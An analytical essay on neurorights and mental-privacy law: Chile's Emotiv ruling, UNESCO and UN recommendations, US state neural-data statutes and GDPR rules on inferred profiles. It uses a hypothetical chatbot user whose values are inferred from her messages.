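In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues raised four concerns in *Nature*: privacy and consent, agency and identity, mental augmentation, and bias. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, these concerns grew into five rights that the Neurorights Foundation now promotes: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias.

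### Whether consent can waive mental privacy

Ienca and Andorno's right to mental privacy covers "any bit or set of brain information about an individual recorded by a neurodevice". They argue that ordinary privacy rules assume people can decide what to disclose. Ruth can leave a sentence out of a message, but she can't hold back part of an EEG recording, which may contain information she doesn't know about. The information is also hard to separate from the brain activity that produces it, so they want the right to protect both.

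People can waive this right by consenting, because the right forbids only "unauthorized" collection, storage and use. Ienca and Andorno ask what the limits of consent should be but don't settle the question.

The foundation's version would keep private "any data obtained from measuring neural activity" and strictly regulate its sale and use. That wording doesn't mention consent, but Yuste and a co-author later wrote that nobody should decode a person's mental activity without that person's consent. The *Nature* article suggested stricter limits on sales, like the rules against selling human organs. Under such rules, Ruth could give her recordings to researchers, just as people can donate a kidney, but she couldn't trade them for a cheaper headset.

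Governments could also override the right. Ienca and Andorno see it as relative, like most privacy rights, so a state may restrict it when necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. They see good initial reasons to allow brain scans without consent, under a warrant, when police reasonably suspect a serious crime. But they leave open whether such a scan would force suspects to incriminate themselves. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, would ban compelled mind reading even with a court order.

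### Cognitive liberty and freedom of thought

Cognitive liberty is older than either list. *On Neurorights* traces it to the early 2000s, when Wrye Sententia and Richard Boire argued that control over one's own consciousness should be a fundamental right. The legal scholar Nita Farahany brought the idea to a wider public in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). Farahany defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and would protect it mainly by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

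Freedom of thought already appears in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. The article distinguishes holding a belief from manifesting it. A state may restrict how people practice a religion, for example to protect public safety, but it may not interfere with the belief itself, even in an emergency. At a minimum, this absolute protection means that no one may be forced to reveal or change their beliefs, or be punished for them. In a 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council noted a warning that some uses of neurotechnology might affect this right by manipulating thoughts.

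Lawyers disagree about whether inferring a thought from outside evidence violates freedom of thought. Those who think it does argue that the right protects little if a state can deduce what it may not force anyone to say. They can cite *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), in which a lawyer had to disclose that he wasn't an Orthodox Christian to avoid a religious oath. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor, holding that states may not make people act in ways that let others conclude what they believe.

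Opponents reply, much as Mainz does about privacy, that people constantly infer each other's thoughts. Juries must infer what a defendant intended, and an absolute right covering every inference would forbid even this. The Greek case also involved compulsion, and the court relied on the freedom to manifest a religion, which is not absolute.

The narrower view is more convincing for that reason. On this view, a government would violate freedom of thought if it searched people's chats for signs that they had abandoned their religion and then punished them, but a chatbot that inferred Ruth's attitude to tradition in order to advise her would not. A secret profile of her that nobody had used would also fall outside the absolute right, so she would have to rely on the right to privacy, which allows exceptions.

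How much protection people get depends on which right applies. A warrant might be enough to justify a compelled brain scan if the scan affects only mental privacy, but nothing could justify it if it violates freedom of thought.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain data in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Yuste's group had advised Chilean politicians on the reform.

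The first major test came from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. He bought an Insight EEG headset from the US company Emotiv and used it with a free account. He complained that he couldn't export his recordings without paying, while Emotiv kept them in its cloud and could use them for research. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it had anonymized the research data.

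In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi. It held that agreeing to terms as a customer isn't consent to research, because consent to research has to be specific. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset's sale and data handling complied with the law.

The ruling gives only limited support to the case for new rights. The court found violations of the constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy, and it also relied on a 2006 law requiring consent to research on people. It might have reached the same result without the amendment. The dispute concerned what Emotiv did with the recordings, so the court didn't have to decide whether they revealed anything about Girardi's thoughts.

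Strict rules about consent can also harm people who can't give it. The medical ethicist Joseph Fins has warned that Chile's reform could disadvantage patients who are conscious but can't speak or move, and who might benefit from brain devices.

### What UNESCO and the UN recommend

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the recommendation also addresses research organizations and private companies.

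A brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions summarizes the main provisions, under which governments should require either an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares neural data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Accepting a legal basis in place of an opt-in weakens the protection, because it allows a state to authorize collection without consent.

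The rules are stricter for employers. They must consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing the technology. Each worker must then opt in individually and be able to leave at any time. Employers may not use the technology for social control, such as enforcing conformity in political opinions. Even with a worker's explicit approval, an employer needs a legal basis to share her data outside the business.

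The Recommendation also covers non-neural data that can reveal mental states. The brochure's examples are eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance, which could indicate a person's emotions or level of consciousness. According to the brochure, these data raise ethical problems similar to those raised by neural data. The Recommendation also calls on governments to address nudging, recommender systems, and marketing to people while they sleep.

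UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report A/81/351, dated August 27, 2026, covers the use of neurotechnology by police, courts and prisons. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the report's ten nonbinding recommendations. Guterres wants states to prohibit all compulsory use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection and attempts to decode thoughts, intentions or memories. This is stricter than Ienca and Andorno's proposal, which might allow a scan under a warrant.

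For voluntary use, the report recommends that consent be free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable, and that suspects have access to an independent lawyer. It calls for rigorous scrutiny of any claim that a suspect agreed, since suspects may feel they have little choice. Guterres also recommends that states recognize neural data as highly sensitive and limit its sale, storage and reuse.

The last point applies to consumer devices as well as police equipment. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports a UN warning that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and use them as evidence. Someone who agreed to a meditation app's terms would then have supplied evidence for a prosecution she didn't foresee.

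### Whether existing rights are enough

In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) argues that the foundation's five rights should not become law. He objects that campaigners claim existing law is inadequate without examining it. He does not oppose protecting the mind, and he defended cognitive liberty as a legal principle in an earlier paper.

The foundation argues that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could hardly have imagined neurotechnology in 1948. Bublitz replies that they wrote its rights in general terms so that courts could apply them to unforeseen cases, and that courts and treaty bodies have developed human rights law ever since. In India, for example, police use an EEG test that is supposed to show whether a suspect experienced the events of a crime. In 2010 the country's Supreme Court held that forcing suspects to take a related brain test violated the existing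 right against self-incrimination, Inside BCI reports.

Bublitz also warns of rights inflation. If every important interest becomes a human right, the label means less, and governments may treat the whole list as aspirations. New rights also limit what elected parliaments can do. Strict control of neural data could obstruct medical research, and a strong right to mental privacy could keep useful evidence out of court.

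Ienca and Andorno anticipated this objection. They cite criteria from the legal scholar Philip Alston, under which a new human right should protect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be able to win wide international agreement and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They think their four rights meet these criteria. They also point to a 1997 UNESCO declaration that recognized a new right not to know one's own genetic information.

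Their proposals satisfy some of these criteria better than others. Few people would deny that the mind is important, and UNESCO's member states agreed on a text. The criterion of precision is harder to meet. Psychological continuity is meant to protect people from unwanted changes to the brain processes behind their preferences, and Ienca and Andorno apply it to advertising that people can't consciously perceive. But every successful argument also changes a person's brain, so courts would need a separate test to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

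### Whether brain data is special

Supporters of neurorights argue that neural data should be treated differently because people produce it involuntarily, it relates closely to their inner lives, and it can identify them. In one experiment that Ienca and Andorno describe, a computer recognized 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to a list of acronyms.

Critics reply that other data has the same features. A person can't choose her DNA, which also identifies her, and Facebook users can't tell which of their likes reveal their politics. These critics think brain recordings pose much the same privacy problems as gene sequencing and online surveillance, at least for now. Ienca and Andorno accept that interrogations and polygraphs threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners did, but argue that neurotechnology gives far more direct and accurate access. That may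 become true, but nobody has yet shown that a headset reveals as much about a person's values as a chat history does.

A philosophical objection draws on Hilary Putnam's 1975 argument that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on the world around her. Many philosophers say the same of the content of thoughts. If a neuron-for-neuron copy of Ruth had grown up with a different but similar father, their brains would be in the same state when each thought "Dad needs me", but they would be thinking about different men. A brain recording alone would not show which man each of them meant.

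Brain recordings can still be harmful, because a decoder needs only a reliable link between signals and thoughts, and a company that knows who is wearing the headset can supply the missing context. But the objection counts against treating the recording as if it were the thought. Bublitz makes a related complaint about the prefix "neuro", since the proposed rights are supposed to protect the person, not her neurons. Guterres's report warns that treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness" could undermine how people understand and value one another.

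Focusing on the brain might also weaken other privacy protections. Critics who use the theory of contextual integrity point out that the same EEG recording raises different issues in a hospital, a police station and a marketing firm, so they think the setting matters more than whether the data came from the brain. They fear that campaigns stressing what is distinctive about brain data will divert effort from strengthening privacy law in general. A legislature that had passed a neurorights bill might think it had dealt with mental privacy while companies kept profiling people from their messages.

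Supporters can answer that a narrow rule is easier to pass, and that headsets should be regulated before a large industry depends on selling the data they collect. The UNESCO text also shows that a campaign about the brain can lead to wider protection. Still, the timing argument supports regulating chatbots too, because companies already use them to build detailed profiles of very large numbers of people.

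In its September 2026 statement *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow a goal. It calls for attention to the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that could interpret and shape people's thinking. The group compares the potential of such systems to that of large language models, which already draw on and influence their users' thoughts and preferences.

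### Whether the gap is in enforcement

Many neuroethicists take a middle position, that existing rights protect the mind in principle but governments need clearer interpretations, more specific laws and regulators able to apply them. The two sides disagree less about this than their slogans suggest. Bublitz would fill any remaining gaps with ordinary legislation, and the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page describes its work at the UN as clarifying and further interpreting international law. *Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of reforms in the global south, reports that some scholars see neurorights as existing human rights rethought for new threats.

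Girardi's case supports this position. He was a former senator who knew the law well, and he still had to go to the Supreme Court to get his recordings deleted. Most customers would never sue over a headset. A new right would not change that unless it came with an authority that could inspect companies without waiting for a complaint.

Enforcement matters even more for inferred values, because people often don't know that a profile exists. Ruth can't complain about a tradition score she has never seen. But better enforcement helps only if the law forbids something, and it is unclear how far existing rights restrict a company that infers values from messages it holds legitimately. There may be gaps in the rules as well as in their enforcement.

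### Whether neurorights would cover Ruth's chats

No device has ever recorded Ruth's brain, so whether a neuroright protects her depends on how its authors worded it.

| Proposal or law | What it protects | Does it cover her profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Ienca and Andorno's mental privacy | Brain information that a device records | No |
| Neurorights Foundation's mental privacy | Data from measuring neural activity | No |
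| Chile's amendment | Mental integrity, especially brain activity and information from it | Probably not |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Neural data and other data that can reveal mental states | Unclear |
| Farahany's cognitive liberty | Self-determination over brain and mental experiences | Probably |

Ienca and Andorno's wording excludes Ruth most clearly. They want to protect information before a person expresses it in speech or writing, and Ruth typed her messages. She never wrote that tradition mattered little to her, but the system inferred this from words she had already sent. Oddly, the right would cover a worthless headset rating of her loyalty but not an accurate profile of her values drawn from months of conversation.

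Another of the foundation's rights, protection from bias, might help her. It applies to machine learning in general, so it could cover a chatbot that rated women as less ambitious than men. It would require the company to profile her more fairly, but not to ask her permission.

Read literally, UNESCO's Recommendation could cover Ruth's messages, since they are non-neural data from which a system can infer mental states. But the brochure's examples are all bodily signals, and the mental states it mentions are temporary, so a lasting priority such as caring for one's family may not count.

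Some advocates have proposed wording that would cover Ruth. Ienca later extended mental privacy to information inferred from "proxy data", and the 2026 comparison of reforms describes mental privacy as protection against both access to mental states and inference about them. This broader wording fits the purpose of mental privacy much better, because it shouldn't matter to Ruth whether a company learned about her values from an electrode or from a message about a festival.

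But a right against all such inferences would also apply to a friend who guesses that Ruth puts her family first. To exclude cases like this, the drafters would have to specify who may infer what, for which purposes, and how long they may keep the result. Data protection laws already deal with those questions, so a right broad enough to protect Ruth would have little to do with the brain in particular.

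## Laws on neural data

US states have mostly protected neural data by adding it to existing privacy laws. Colorado did so first, in 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut followed. In 2026 Vermont passed a list of neurological rights, and California banned employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data.

More of the devices these laws concern are now on sale. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes earbuds with EEG sensors that play sounds to deepen the wearer's sleep. It also describes a Meta wristband that reads muscle signals so that users can write WhatsApp messages by moving a finger across any surface.

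### How the state laws compare

The laws differ in which parts of the nervous system they cover. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves connecting them to the rest of the body. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four laws, and *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) lists the duties that come with them. *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) reproduces the text of California's new workplace law.

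| Law and start date | Nervous system | Data from non-neural sources | Consent | Who must comply | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Not expressly excluded | Opt-in | Organizations above a size threshold, including nonprofits | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California (consumers), January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | No opt-in, but people can limit some uses | For-profit businesses above a size threshold | State privacy agency and attorney general |
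| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Opt-in, with separate consent for sharing, research and marketing | Organizations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central only | Not expressly excluded | Opt-in, except for some necessary processing | Businesses that control sensitive data or sell personal data, and larger ones generally | Attorney general |
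| California (workers), January 2027 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Ban, with no exception for consent | Public and private employers | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

Colorado's law on neural data may cover few consumer products, if any. It protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data used, or intended to be used, to identify people. Researchers have identified volunteers from their brain responses, but Victory points out that companies don't currently use neural data this way. Where the law applies, a company needs consent before it processes sensitive data, and if someone withdraws consent, it has to delete the data or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible. It must also ask for consent again if a person hasn't interacted with the company for 24 months, which is a form of renewable consent.

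Montana's legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law, but the law's duties still apply only to organizations that offer genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. A headset maker that does neither may have no duties under the law, a gap that may be accidental.

Connecticut's law applies to businesses of any size in the state that control sensitive data, but it covers only data from the central nervous system. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate this from data from the peripheral nervous system, because the two systems are so closely linked. According to Spivack and Victory, a business doesn't need consent for processing that is reasonably necessary for its intended purpose, which might include much of what a headset does for its wearer. The business always needs consent to sell the recordings.

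### California's two conditions

California's consumer law defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system and is not "inferred from nonneural information". The law's stricter rules for sensitive information apply to neural data only when a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about someone. Otherwise, the business can treat it like ordinary personal information.

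A headband that uses EEG only to move a cursor meets only the first condition. A chatbot that rates Ruth's respect for tradition from her messages meets only the second, because it infers a characteristic without using neural data. A headband that produced the same rating from her EEG would meet both.

The laws are less clear when a company combines neural data with other information. Suppose the headband's app also reads Ruth's messages and calculates the rating from both the messages and her EEG. The EEG recording is still neural data, but the company could argue that it inferred the rating from non-neural information.

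Even if both conditions are met, the company doesn't need Ruth's permission. She can tell it to use the data only for what an average customer would reasonably expect from the product and for certain business purposes. If it uses the data for anything else, it has to notify her that she has this right. But the company can go ahead unless she finds the notice and acts on it, which falls well short of valid consent. If the company advertised the headband as a way to discover one's values, inferring them would be an expected use, so limiting the company to expected uses wouldn't stop it.

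### Three products that reach the same conclusion

Suppose three companies each conclude that Ruth cares little about tradition. One sells an EEG headband, another sells a wristband that reads muscle signals, and the third runs her chatbot. Nobody has shown that a headband or wristband can infer values reliably, but the laws' definitions don't depend on accuracy. In the table, each company is large enough for the laws to apply, and for the workplace law, Ruth's employer uses the product to monitor her.

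| Law | EEG headband | Muscle-signal wristband | Chatbot that reads text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Only if used to identify people | Only if used to identify people | No |
| California (consumers) | Yes | Probably | No |
| Montana | Only if the company also handles genetic data | Unclear, and only with genetic data | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | No | No |
| California (workers) | Yes | Probably | No, unless it infers emotions |

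The wristband is the hardest to classify. Its sensors pick up electrical activity in muscles, which contract when nerves signal them to. A regulator could treat this as measuring the peripheral nervous system or one of its effects. Montana's law expressly excludes effects such as "motor activity", while California's lists no such exclusions. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think that coverage of these devices often depends on unsettled questions of definition. California's stricter rules don't apply if the company uses the signals only to turn finger movements into text, but they probably do if it studies the signals for signs of what Ruth cares about.

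The chatbot doesn't collect neural data under any of the definitions. Colorado and Connecticut don't expressly exclude inferences from text, but a company that reads Ruth's messages isn't measuring her nervous system. Victory notes that typing involves nerve signals traveling to the hands, so a very literal reading of a broad definition could cover it. But treating everything people type as neural data could make the laws unworkable.

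Such definitions can treat the same words differently depending on how they were written. If Ruth used the wristband to write to her parents about the festival, the signals it picked up might be neural data under California law. Typing the same message on her phone would not produce neural data, although a company could draw the same conclusion about her views on tradition from either version.

### The laws passed in 2026

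California's workplace law, AB 1883, bars employers from using surveillance tools that rely on AI to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional states, even if the employees consent. UNESCO's Recommendation would let workers opt in, but under AB 1883 employers can't get around the ban by pressuring workers to agree. Employers face penalties of up to $500 per violation.

The ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the source of the data. The wetlands company would break the law if it ran Ruth's messages through a model to detect stress. It probably wouldn't if it used the model to rate how much she valued achievement, because a lasting priority isn't an emotional state. The law doesn't mention values or religious beliefs.

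It also has exceptions. Some employers in aviation, defense and space can use such tools where reasonably necessary to comply with federal rules or contracts. Another clause preserves the use of surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but its wording is ambiguous, so a trucking company might argue that it permits EEG caps that detect drowsy drivers.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AB 1883 with other new limits on AI at work, including a ban on relying only on AI to fire or discipline someone. A manager who used a value profile against Ruth might therefore have to involve another person in the decision, even though the profile itself was legal.

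Vermont took the opposite approach, granting broad rights with no means of enforcing them. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), which also covers AI in health care and human services, lists six rights. They include freedom of thought, protection from unauthorized access to brain activity, and "mental and neural data privacy". The last could arguably cover Ruth's chats, since it includes mental as well as neural data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers point out that the law doesn't explain how people can exercise these rights or what companies must do, and provides no way to enforce them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, the state also passed a general privacy law, which its attorney general will enforce from January 2028.

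### No national standard

A federal bill, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), would create a common US definition of neural data. It would also direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to study data that can reveal thoughts, emotions and cognitive states. The study could cover much more than brain recordings, but it wouldn't give Ruth any right to refuse inferences about her.

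The bill had not advanced when Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers reviewed it in the first half of 2026, and they didn't expect it to advance in an election year. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

For now, the FTC relies mainly on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could use this power against a headset company that promised not to profile its customers and then profiled them. A company that made no promises would be harder to challenge, because the FTC Act doesn't require privacy policies or give customers a right to see or delete their data. Antonopoulos adds in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to judge practices case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices.

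The Neurorights Foundation's 2024 review examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies before most of the state laws had taken effect. It found that 29 of the companies kept broad access to customers' recordings. While 73% had online privacy policies covering their products, 60% told customers nothing about their neural data in particular, so even a customer who read everything a company published might not have learned what would happen to her recordings. These figures describe policies, not what the companies did with the recordings, and some companies may have changed their terms since.

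### Whether the source of the data is the right test

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) accepts that the law should protect neural data but argues that this is far from enough to protect mental privacy, because companies can use AI to learn a great deal about people's mental activity from other data. Solove also objects that many definitions of neural data leave out the peripheral nervous system. Of the first four state laws, only Connecticut's leaves it out, so including it everywhere would fix only a small part of the problem.

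Data from the body can be at least as revealing as data from the brain. Victory gives the example of a company that infers someone's emotions from her heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech. The brain scientists Cohen and Halassa argue in *The brain is overrated, part 2* (2026) that everyday wearables can often reveal more about the mind by measuring the body than by measuring the brain. A law that covers only brain signals would give companies a reason to use other sensors that might work better anyway.

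Some critics would regulate particular inferences or uses instead. The World Economic Forum (2025) wants regulators to protect people from harmful inferences about their mental and health states, whatever the data source. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief for Girardi in the Chilean case, argues for rules based on use. Muñoz thinks such rules would protect people without obstructing basic research. Scientists who collect and share brain recordings now face definitions of neural data that vary from state to state.

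Rules on how data is used could also fill a gap in companies' contracts. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found no major neurotechnology provider whose terms explicitly forbid using a device's output to make decisions about jobs or insurance. A disclaimer that a focus score isn't a medical diagnosis doesn't stop an employer from asking to see the score. A law against using inferred values in hiring would protect Ruth whether the values came from a headband or a chatbot.

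Two of the state laws already include tests based on how neural data is used, and neither works well. Colorado's test covers only data used for identification, which isn't how companies typically use it. California's test depends on why a company processes the data, which the company knows far better than any regulator. A regulator can easily see that a headset has electrodes, but has to examine the company's software and records to learn how it uses the recordings.

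Dropping the source test raises another difficulty, which Solove discusses in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026). Many privacy laws protect sensitive data more strictly than ordinary data, but AI can infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones, which makes it nearly impossible to decide which data to call sensitive. If a message about a festival counts as sensitive because it reveals an attitude to tradition, many other everyday messages would have to count too. A rule limited to devices that record neural activity at least avoids this problem.

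### The defense of special rules

*Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* argues for "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that legislatures should write specific laws for brain data, as they did for genetic information, without necessarily creating a new human right. Such laws could fit the technology better than general privacy rules do. Montana shows a risk of copying genetic law too closely, since its rules for genetics companies may not cover the companies that make headsets.

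Colorado's legislators gave another reason when they passed their law. They found that collecting neural data always involves some involuntary disclosure, and that people who consent to a limited use may not know what they are revealing or how much. This is a good reason for strict rules on headset recordings. It isn't a reason to leave text out of them, because Wang, Taft and colleagues found that people also often fail to notice what text reveals.

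Some defenders also want to protect the conclusions that companies draw from neural data. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, recommends treating both the data and inferences from it as sensitive from the start, and thinks the UN is moving toward this approach. That would cover a headband's recording of Ruth and the rating of her values based on it, but not the same rating from a chatbot.

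### What the OECD and European advisers recommend

Genser was responding to an October 2026 paper by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper examined 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sorted their data into four types: physiological data, non-physiological data, "inferred data" such as conclusions about a person's emotions, and supporting data such as details of the device. Most said they were unsure how the law classified neural data and how rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together.

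The paper recommends that governments:

- clarify how the law classifies neural data, and which companies are responsible for deciding how to use it and which only handle it for others
- set common technical standards and build secure ways to share data
- cooperate more closely across borders

OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki argued against a single set of rules for every product, because companies collect and use neural data in such different ways. The OECD wants the rules to reflect each product's setting, purpose and risks. Muñoz takes a similar position, but the OECD paper still treats neural data as a category that needs its own policy.

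Genser also noted that the firms reported dealing with medical device regulators but almost never with data protection authorities. Better definitions won't achieve much if those authorities rarely deal with the companies. The UK's privacy regulator plans to consult the public on guidance for neural data in early 2027.

The European Group on Ethics considers data protection alone too narrow. In its September 2026 statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the group argues that systems combining AI with neurotechnology differ fundamentally from conventional digital systems. They could infer a person's hidden mental states, adapt as they interact with her, personalize their influence on her, and shape her thinking through continuous feedback. For example, a headband might detect that its wearer was losing interest in a message and change the message until she responded. The group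 acknowledges that these abilities are still unevenly developed. It recommends coordinated action across many areas of regulation, in proportion to the systems' current and plausible future abilities.

This argument for special treatment is better than one based on the recordings alone, because it concerns what a system can do to a person as well as what it can learn about her. But a chatbot can also infer what Ruth cares about, adapt its answers and observe how she responds, without measuring her nervous system.

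## General privacy and AI law on inferred values

Laws on neural data don't cover a chatbot that only reads text, so Ruth would have to rely on general privacy and AI law. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers inferred profiles and also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. How much it protects her depends on what the profile reveals and what the company does with it. US law varies by state and gives her fewer ways to refuse.

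### Whether the profile is personal data

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and asks the company for her value profile. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Her messages clearly qualify, but the company might argue that the ratings are its own analysis. Two relevant rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted a 1995 directive with nearly the same definition.

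In *Joined Cases C‑141/12 and C‑372/12* (2014), usually called *YS*, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal documents in which officials had assessed their cases. The court held that the facts about the applicants in those documents were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The lawyer Jacqueline Clover explains that this applied even where the analysis contained details such as an applicant's name and nationality. The right of access is meant to let people check whether data about them is accurate, and the court thought an applicant couldn't check a legal analysis this way.

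The CJEU reached a different result in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. According to the court's summary, the definition includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

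Ruth's rating for tradition meets all three tests because it describes her, the company uses it to adapt the chatbot to her, and it changes the advice she gets. It also resembles an examiner's comment more than a legal analysis, because she can judge whether it is right. The rating is therefore almost certainly personal data, even if it is wrong. A general pattern, such as a tendency for people who skip religious festivals to rate tradition low, relates to nobody in particular, so it isn't personal data until the company applies it to someone.

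### Whether it is special category data

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies. The category includes data revealing political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, but the law doesn't mention values. Ruth's profile would qualify only if her ratings revealed something on the list.

Personal data can reveal sensitive facts indirectly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian anticorruption law required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The EU Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. Pinsent Masons' *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data* explains that data falls in the special category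 if someone could work out a sensitive fact from it by comparison or deduction.

The court applied the rule to online tracking in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). If Facebook's owner collects data about a user's visits to a political party's website, for example, and links it to their account, it processes special category data if this can reveal a listed fact. The law firm Fieldfisher notes that neither the company's purpose nor the accuracy of the data matters. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the court added that an order for medicine can be health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

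The fact can also concern someone other than the user. Ruth's request for help with her apology reveals her parents' religion as well as something about her own, so the message is probably special category data. Her tradition rating probably is too if the system based it on that message, although the Schwartz value also covers customs unrelated to religion. Her rating for protecting nature is harder to classify. In 2009 Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could count as a philosophical belief, but it was applying equality law rather than data protection law, and a high questionnaire score is much vaguer than such a belief. Her low rating for wealth probably falls outside the special categories.

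Other intimate inferences have the same problem. In *Can inferred insecurity about physical traits be regulated as sensitive data?*, Foong discusses a platform that detects a user pausing on videos about cosmetic surgery and infers that she is unhappy with her looks. Foong finds it unclear whether such inferences count as sensitive data, because an insecurity isn't a diagnosis, and wants the law to name them expressly. Naming values as well would remove much of the doubt about Ruth's profile, but the law would then also cover a great deal of ordinary conversation.

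### Legal bases other than consent

For ordinary personal data, consent is only one of six possible legal bases. A chatbot company would most likely turn to two others, its contract with the user or its legitimate interests. The CJEU read both narrowly in the Meta case:

- Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable", so that the company couldn't deliver the main thing it promised without it.
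- A company can rely on a legitimate interest only if it tells users what the interest is, does no more than is strictly necessary for it, and users' interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Ruth's company would struggle with the contract argument, because a chatbot can advise her on two jobs by asking how much salary matters to her, without keeping a rating. The argument would be stronger if the company sold the product specifically as an adviser that learns its user's priorities.

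Legitimate interest is more promising for the company. The court doubted that Meta's wish to improve its product could override users' rights, partly because users wouldn't expect such extensive processing. But Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that the case concerned data gathered outside Facebook, from other websites and other Meta services. The ruling left open what a company may do with data people give it directly, as Ruth gave her messages to the chatbot. She would expect the chatbot to use them to answer her, though perhaps not to rate her on 19 values. If the company relied on legitimate interest, she could object, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. If she objected to direct marketing, it would have to stop whatever its grounds.

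Whichever basis the company uses, it would also need one of the GDPR's listed exceptions to process special category data. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, but under the Meta ruling a user must have deliberately chosen to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. Ruth did not do this in a private chat. So the company may need her explicit consent for the tradition rating but not for the wealth rating, even though both came from the same conversations.

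The court held that a dominant social network can still obtain valid consent from its users, but that its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they gave it freely, and that the company has to prove they did.

### What Ruth can see, correct and have explained

The GDPR gives people several rights over their data, which work better for what Ruth wrote than for what the company concluded.

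| Right | Ruth's messages | Her inferred ratings |
|---|---|---|
| See them | Yes | Yes, with limits for trade secrets and other people's rights |
| Correct them | Yes | Unclear, because a rating is partly an opinion |
| Delete them | Often, for example if she withdraws consent and no other basis applies | The same |
| Move them to another service | Yes, if the company relies on consent or a contract | No, according to EU regulators' guidance |
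| Have the logic explained | Not applicable | Only if they feed into a significant automated decision |

The uncertainty about correction comes from *Nowak*, where the court held that an exam candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers afterwards, because the answers are meant to record what he knew at the time. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. Ruth can argue that her rating is meant to describe her, so it is inaccurate if it describes her wrongly. That is a better argument than the one the company might make, that the rating accurately records what its model concluded and so needs no correction. Her answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire would be good evidence of whether the rating describes her correctly.

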